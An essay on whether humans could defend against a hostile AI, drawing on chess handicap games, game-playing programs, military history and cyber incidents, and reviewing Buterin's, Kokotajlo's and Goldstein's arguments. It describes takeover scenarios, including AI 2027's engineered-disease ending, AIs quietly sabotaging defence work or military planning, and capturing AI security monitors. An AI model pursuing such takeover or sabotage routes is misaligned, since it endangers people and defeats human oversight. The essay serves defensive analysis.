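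When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Chess players commonly count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. titotal's plan was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, titotal would have 27 points to Stockfish's 18, a lead of 50 per cent instead of the initial 30, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

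Smaller handicaps helped titotal much less. He won about half the games when Stockfish played without two bishops, but needed about 50 games to win one when Stockfish played without a rook. The extra rook starts in a corner and is mostly useful late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. People with more resources than an AI might have a similar problem if they couldn't use them quickly.

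titotal concluded that some material advantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome. That is probably true, but Stockfish was the wrong program for finding out how large they have to be. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. Without a queen it is losing against good replies whatever it does, so it has little reason to choose the moves that would confuse a person most.

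Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, now has versions made for playing at odds. They expect human errors and keep the position complicated until one happens. These are some of their results beside titotal's:

| Program and handicap | Human opponents | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, no queen | titotal, rated about 1100 | Won 1 game in 10 |
| Stockfish, no rook | titotal | Won nearly all of about 50 games |
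| Leela, no rook, slow games | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Leela, no rook, fast games | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Leela, queen given for a knight, fast games | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Lost by 14 to 20 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the slow games, which were played at a chess club in Jerusalem that November. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to 12 opponents at once. Each player received an accuracy score, which compares their moves with a top program's. Nobody who started a rook ahead beat Leela with less than 97 per cent accuracy, and some players lost with more than 90 per cent. This is much like Biddle's finding that the Iraqis would have needed an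 almost error-free defence.

According to the same article, a person now has to be nearly an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against Leela when it plays without a queen. Two years earlier, titotal, a far weaker player, won easily. The comparison isn't exact, because titotal may have had more time to think, but the program's design clearly matters a great deal.

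*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a queen-for-knight contest that offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Xiong succeeded, and he said that playing many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped. People resisting an AI takeover might not get to practise first.

More time to think helped the humans more than anything else. Without a rook, Leela played at a rating of about 2900 when its opponents had three minutes plus two seconds a move, but at about 2300 in the slow games. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 per cent. An advantage in skill was therefore much more dangerous when people had to respond quickly, which supports the writers who worry about the speed of AI decisions.

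### Why chess is a weak guide to war

titotal thinks that real conflict, unlike chess, allows secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which would favour the more intelligent side. But real conflict also allows humans to unplug their opponent. titotal points out that intelligence is little help against a missile already heading for the AI's servers, and that a rogue AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for electricity. One reader objected that catching it early would itself be a contest of intelligence. Nobody knows what real advantage would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess, and titotal doesn't claim to know.

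AI has also beaten the best human players in games that hide information. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. In Stratego, a board game about war, players can't see which enemy piece is which, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15 games, drawing 4 and losing 1.

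Generals.io is closer to a real campaign. Each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it, and both move simultaneously every half second. Holding more land produces more troops, so small early mistakes can decide the game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that was trained for a week on four processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Some of its advantage may come from making two moves a second without getting tired.

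These results partly support Weisiger, since the programs lost some games to people. Zhang and Sandholm explain that in a game with hidden information, even a perfect player will sometimes lose to someone who moves at random. But Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against a random player, so unpredictability alone gave almost no protection. Unpredictability helps mainly when the opponents are close in skill. Obscuro uses it too, sometimes choosing at random between good moves so that opponents can't learn its habits.

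An occasional human win protects people more if it ends the AI's attempt than if the AI can try again. If an AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning each contest and needs to win five in a row, it succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. If it can keep trying until it wins once, it succeeds within five attempts 99.97 per cent of the time. A takeover attempt is more like the first case if people would notice and punish it, and more like the second if it could fail in secret.

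The Stratego match also bears on Weisiger's prediction about blind spots. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that didn't adapt to him, and he won only once. But people needed a computer to find the flaw in the Go program, and nobody reported a similar computer search for flaws in the Stratego program.

Obscuro also gained less and less from extra thinking time. A version with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4 per cent against one with a sixteenth, but a version with 16 seconds scored only 52.3 per cent against one with eight. If war is similar, an AI that already plans well might gain little from a much larger data centre.

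All these matches started with roughly equal forces, so they don't show whether skill could overcome both hidden information and a large disadvantage in forces. The Stratego and Generals.io programs also learned by playing huge numbers of games in exact simulators. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that a fast and accurate simulator can reproduce, which don't yet include war.

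Small Wars Journal argues that the American military has something nearly as good in its recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations. These would certainly help an AI learn routine work, but it could also learn the wrong lesson from an exercise. If, as Van Riper says, the organisers of Millennium Challenge were restricting his moves in the later stages, an AI that learned from those stages would have learned to beat an enemy who could not fight freely.

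### How an AI differs from any army

An army has to train each new soldier, while an AI system can copy whatever it has learned. If one drone learned to get past a new kind of jammer, the rest could be updated within minutes, as long as they could still communicate. But copies also share weaknesses. Suppose a trick has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of 1,000 units. If the units are independent, it fools about 100 of them, and there is almost no chance that it fools them all. If they are identical, the average is still 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the trick fools all of them and a 90 per cent chance that it fools none.

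Machines also don't desert the way many Iraqi soldiers did in 2003. Small Wars Journal notes that AI systems don't suddenly lose their will or confidence. Suppression relies mostly on soldiers taking cover to save their lives, so it would work less well against machines, and an attacker would have to destroy them or blind their sensors. But the people working for an AI could still get frightened and leave, and a system that relied on them would be as vulnerable to desertion as the Iraqi army was.

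An army usually gets its food, fuel and ammunition from people on its own side. A rogue AI would depend at first on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that belonged to its opponents. No army in Biddle's studies fought an enemy who controlled its electricity. Data centres are also obvious targets. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes how the war with Iran made them both a source of military power and one of its most vulnerable parts. An AI could survive the loss of one data centre if it had stored a copy elsewhere, but the copy would need a computer to run on before it could do anything.

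An AI might already be working for its opponent, which would be an advantage even further from ordinary war. Claude was part of the system that American planners used against Iran. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will give AI agents work in logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations over the next few years. A hostile system in that position might not have to search for its opponent's forces, because it could be keeping the records of their locations. It would also have the surveillance networks and data that Feldstein says take decades to build. According to ScienceBlog, an attacker who takes over an AI security monitor in effect gains access to the whole network.

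Such a system could do harm without giving an order, for example by recommending slightly worse plans or sending spare parts to the wrong base. Breaking Defense (2026) mentions Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors by accident, and deliberate errors could be harder to find. Lindsay's point about people still matters, because human staff carry out many of the steps and could refuse or switch to another system if they noticed something wrong. An air gap would give less protection than Weisiger expects, because it doesn't keep out an AI that the organisation has already installed on the isolated network.

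## What the evidence implies for hardening defences

An air gap is one form of hardening, which means making people, systems and institutions harder to find, break into, deceive or disable. The Gulf War suggests that hardening could work even against a much better-equipped attacker, because most of the damage done by American sensors and guns depended on Iraqi mistakes. Defenders can correct mistakes without matching the attacker's technology, but it's less clear how many they must correct to benefit much.

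### Fixing one weakness or all of them

In simulations of the battle of 73 Easting, the Iraqis gained almost nothing by correcting only their positions or only their warning system, but correcting both raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50. If other defences work like this, an organisation that fixes its weaknesses one at a time may spend most of its budget before it gets much protection. It might also wrongly conclude that hardening doesn't work and give up halfway.

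Partial hardening helps more when defences come in layers, so that a thief with a stolen password still has other checks to pass, than when an attacker needs only one weakness. Suppose a company has ten weaknesses, and an attacker who needs only one has a 50 per cent chance of finding each. The attacker gets in 99.9 per cent of the time. Fixing five of the weaknesses lowers this only to 97 per cent, and fixing nine still leaves 50 per cent. Now suppose the attacker has to get past five obstacles in a row, with a 90 per cent chance at each. The attacker succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and strengthening just one obstacle to stop half of all attempts cuts this to 33 per cent.

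RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded through a remote access portal without multi-factor authentication, an extra check such as a code sent to a phone. A senator said "cybersecurity 101" could have stopped it. As in the simulation, one missing measure let the attackers in despite whatever other defences the organisation had. Adding that inexpensive measure would have stopped this attack, although determined intruders might have looked for another way in.

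The simulated Iraqis also gained more from a partial correction when the attacker was weaker. Correcting only the warning system more than doubled American losses when the Americans lacked thermal sights, but made no difference when they had them. Limiting an AI system's capabilities might therefore make incomplete defences against it more valuable.

One tank battle can't establish any of this for hospitals or power grids. Biddle chose two errors out of many, and the simulated Iraqis already met American standards in everything else, so correcting one of the two left them with only one error. The simulation also measured American losses, whereas a hospital's main aim is to keep its machines working. The NCSC judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026, so basic measures still help a lot in computer security. The simulation is more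 relevant to the strongest attackers, such as the models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network.

### Military methods in civilian life

Organisations that can't hide their buildings can still hide some of their computer systems. A water company, for example, can take the login page for its pumps off the public internet so that automated scans don't find it.

Defenders need to vary their software as well as the locations of their systems. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Being in different places didn't protect the computers because they all ran the same program. A hospital group could reduce this risk by using different security products at different sites, though its staff would have to learn and maintain more than one.

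Defenders can use deception to detect intruders. A bank, for example, can leave a fake administrator password in a file that no employee has any reason to open. If somebody tries the password, the bank knows that an intruder has read the file. This costs almost nothing, but deception between governments, such as faking missile movements, might start a war. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a warning from an American special operations leader that such deception makes a large war more likely.

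Backups need to be out of the attacker's reach. Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly by luck. The malware wiped every copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. A town hall could get the same protection deliberately by keeping copies of its land records on drives in a locked cupboard, and it could practise restoring them.

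A power station can isolate its controls and still let engineers elsewhere read its instruments. It can send the readings over an optical cable that has a transmitter at the station and only a receiver at the other end, so nobody can send a command back over it. But somebody still has to bring in software updates, and a worm like Stuxnet could come in with them.

The Iraqi commander at 73 Easting did not react when his observation posts went silent. A pipeline company can avoid this mistake by having every sensor report once a minute and treating a missing report as a possible break-in. The main difficulty is false alarms. If 1,000 sensors each miss one report in a thousand because of ordinary faults, the control room gets about one false alarm a minute. Waiting until the same sensor misses three reports in a row would cut this to about one every two years, if the faults were independent,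 but it would give an attacker three minutes before the alarm. An attacker might also keep sending normal reports, as Stuxnet did when it replayed old readings to the operators at Natanz. The control room can make this harder by sending each sensor an unpredictable challenge that only the real device can answer.

Some attacks give the victim no signal. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese attackers had used Claude against 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the attackers only because they were using its platform, where its staff look for abuse. Those staff would not have seen the attack if the attackers had run a model on their own computers.

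### Buterin's case for defence

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario with two endings. In one, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that this victory is much too easy. He objected that the attacker becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029.

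Buterin's most detailed example is airborne disease. He suggests that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that quickly tell people they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, causes perhaps 16 new cases per case in a population without immunity. Here is what a standard epidemic model implies as each measure is added:

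| Measures in place | New cases per case | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Nearly everyone |
| Cleaner air | 4 | About 98% |
| Cleaner air and rapid tests | 1.3 | About 45% |
| All three | 0.9 | Very few, because outbreaks die out |

The first measure does almost nothing by itself, much as in the tank battle. But cleaner air alone would stop a disease that each infected person passed to only two others. Buterin's factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. People who stay at home after a positive test, for example, gain nothing from the filters at work.

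Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, though he doesn't promise that people would win such a war cleanly. He lists three conditions for his defences to work: the AI must not control the local authorities that run physical security, must not be able to hack every defence at once, and must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

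He thinks the second condition is achievable because developers with good enough AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To meet the third, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. Politicians, officials and key company staff could get it first, since their decisions matter most in a short crisis.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a friendly AI and a capable company could foil any particular plan of attack if they prepared carefully, but he doubted that they would exist. In the bad ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. Kokotajlo also thought that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would probably lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, because building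 physical infrastructure takes years. His reply is convincing if the attacker needs new factories, but much less so if it needs only a cleverer plan or a way to sabotage the defence.

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised what is probably the most serious problem, which is that people would depend on the best AIs to invent the defences. In the scenario those AIs are all on the same side, and they could deliberately do the work badly. Davidson suggested having human experts and the AI separately list the 50 most promising defences. If the AI missed a good idea that the experts had found, this would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that a company's staff would never agree on whether the AI was evil or had merely chosen different priorities.

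Defences that people can check for themselves are less exposed to Demski's objection. Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter, whoever designed it, but a vaccine or a million lines of code is much harder to check. This is a reason to start with Buterin's simplest proposals. Yet most buildings still don't have ultraviolet lamps, even though the lamps already exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, similarly asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis caused by AI.

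The evidence on software since then is mixed. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that Anthropic launched a project in April 2026 that used AI to find flaws in widely used software. Within a month, its partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, but developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported issues. Finding flaws before release, as Buterin proposes, would avoid some of this backlog, but it wouldn't fix the software already running in power stations.

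Attackers have also gained. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested AI agents on hacking challenges that people had generally struggled with, even with an AI model's help. The agents solved every one in under an hour. The long time people need to plan and coordinate a complex cyberattack also protects defenders, and CNAS (2025) warned that AI could remove that protection. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to benefit first and defenders later. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) agrees that defenders could gain more in the end, because they can put delays and obstacles in an attacker's way, but calls that outcome "far from guaranteed". Even if defenders do eventually gain the advantage, an AI system that attacks before then could still win.

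Buterin's approach would do worst after a sudden breakthrough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a case in which whoever first makes some "magic leap" quickly finds all the other improvements and takes over everything. He and Kokotajlo agree on more than their exchange suggests, since both want more time and both worry about building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be good.

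Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how far defences can replace control of the attacker. Buterin wants to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He added that the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy whatever defences people build.

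### RAND's advice to the American military

Burdette and colleagues at RAND recommended in January 2026 that American forces use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". According to ScienceBlog, mass means buying many cheap machines, accepting that some will be lost, and not adding expensive features to each one. The team also wants steady investment in deception. Past successes, such as the phantom armies that misled Germany before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs.

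Both ideas have civilian uses. Fifty small generators are harder to knock out than one large power station, though they usually produce more expensive electricity. Mission command would let a hospital's night manager disconnect the building from a regional network without waiting for approval, which would help most when an attacker had cut the phone lines. But a frightened manager could also shut down a working system for no reason.

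To improve cyber resilience, the team advises using AI to write software with fewer flaws, so that attackers have less to exploit. Another paper from RAND looks at what happens after an attack succeeds, and argues that withstanding and recovering from disruption becomes more important as the risks from AI grow. It suggests that a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it recovers better than its rivals.

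The RAND team was advising an army about human enemies, and some of its advice could backfire in an AI takeover. A fleet of 10,000 cheap robot aircraft is hard for a rival air force to destroy, but if they all run the same software, an AI that breaks into one may be able to take control of them all. People worried mainly about takeover might accept a smaller fleet with several kinds of software and human pilots for some of the aircraft.

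### Watching the AI and limiting what it sees

Defenders can also reduce an information advantage by learning more about the AI and letting it learn less about them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a standard model of why wars start to argue for monitoring. The paper considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over. If each side thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both would do better to split everything equally. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects to get 56 per cent, and no split can satisfy both.

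Goldstein therefore proposes better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games that include AI. He admits that nobody can convert a test score into a chance of victory. Better measurement might also show the AI that it was likely to win. War would then be less likely, but people would have to accept peace on worse terms.

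Rapid growth in AI abilities can also give people a reason to attack an AI first. If they expect it to be much stronger next year, they can't trust it to keep a bargain it makes today. The AI may expect this and attack even sooner. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems.

Such limits would require governments to know what AI companies are doing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would have companies disclose how much of their AI research they have automated. IFP, an American think tank, wants government and industry to develop technology for verifying claims about AI development.

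Goldstein also wants AI systems to have very different designs, so that it's harder for them to act together. In an example he borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Demski's comments on Buterin's essay suggest that this variety could be hard to achieve, because even hundreds of AI companies would probably use similar training methods and data.

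Some of Goldstein's other ideas would give AI systems less reason to fight. He suggests letting them own property and trade with people, or giving them a territory such as Antarctica, so that any war might stay near its borders. These proposals depend on the AI wanting what people can offer, and he says his model doesn't apply to an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting people.

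Limiting what AI systems observe is simpler in principle. A program that books hospital appointments doesn't need access to the security cameras or the staff's home addresses. A military planner could give one system the maps and another the positions of friendly forces, and let only a few officers see both. But combining data is much of what makes AI useful, so every such limit sacrifices some usefulness, and managers will be tempted to remove it.

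Defenders might also feed a hostile AI false data. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warns that as militaries rely more on AI, corrupting data could become a military strategy and seriously affect civilians who use the same data. A false road map that misled an AI's drones could also misdirect an ambulance.

### What hardening costs and what it can't reach

Strong protection is expensive and unpleasant to work under. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues concluded that keeping AI companies' important research ideas from capable foreign governments might take isolated buildings, intensive background checks, separate supply chains and restrictions on staff travel and communication. Some of these measures could need government support and years of preparation. The paper leaves each organisation to decide which ideas justify such measures.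 A hospital or town council could afford very little of this, which is another reason to start with cheap measures such as offline backups.

Secrecy also conflicts with monitoring. An isolated laboratory is harder for spies to enter, but also for outside inspectors, who might be the only people able to notice that an AI was misbehaving. One compromise is to keep the model secret while publishing its test results and reports of any serious incidents. Similarly, publishing a program's code helps attackers look for flaws but also lets anyone report them.

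Many of the new defences run on AI themselves. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will help overstretched security teams detect threats and fix weaknesses. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt" AI agents for defending networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. This is probably sensible against human criminals, because human defenders can't keep up with automated attacks. But if the attacker is a hostile AI, the defending agents could be copies of it or share its weaknesses. A network owner could use a different company's model for defence and keep a simple off switch that no model controls, but would have to manage without the defending model whenever someone used the switch.

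Hardening does little about authority that people give away willingly, since an AI that already runs a system doesn't have to break in. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that the war with Iran showed that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss both the risks of relying too much on AI and "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

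Practice at working without AI would make it easier to take authority back from it. A city could run its ambulance service by radio and paper for one day a year. If the ambulances arrived much later than usual, the city would learn how dependent it had become on the software, but it might still decide that the software saved too many lives to give up.
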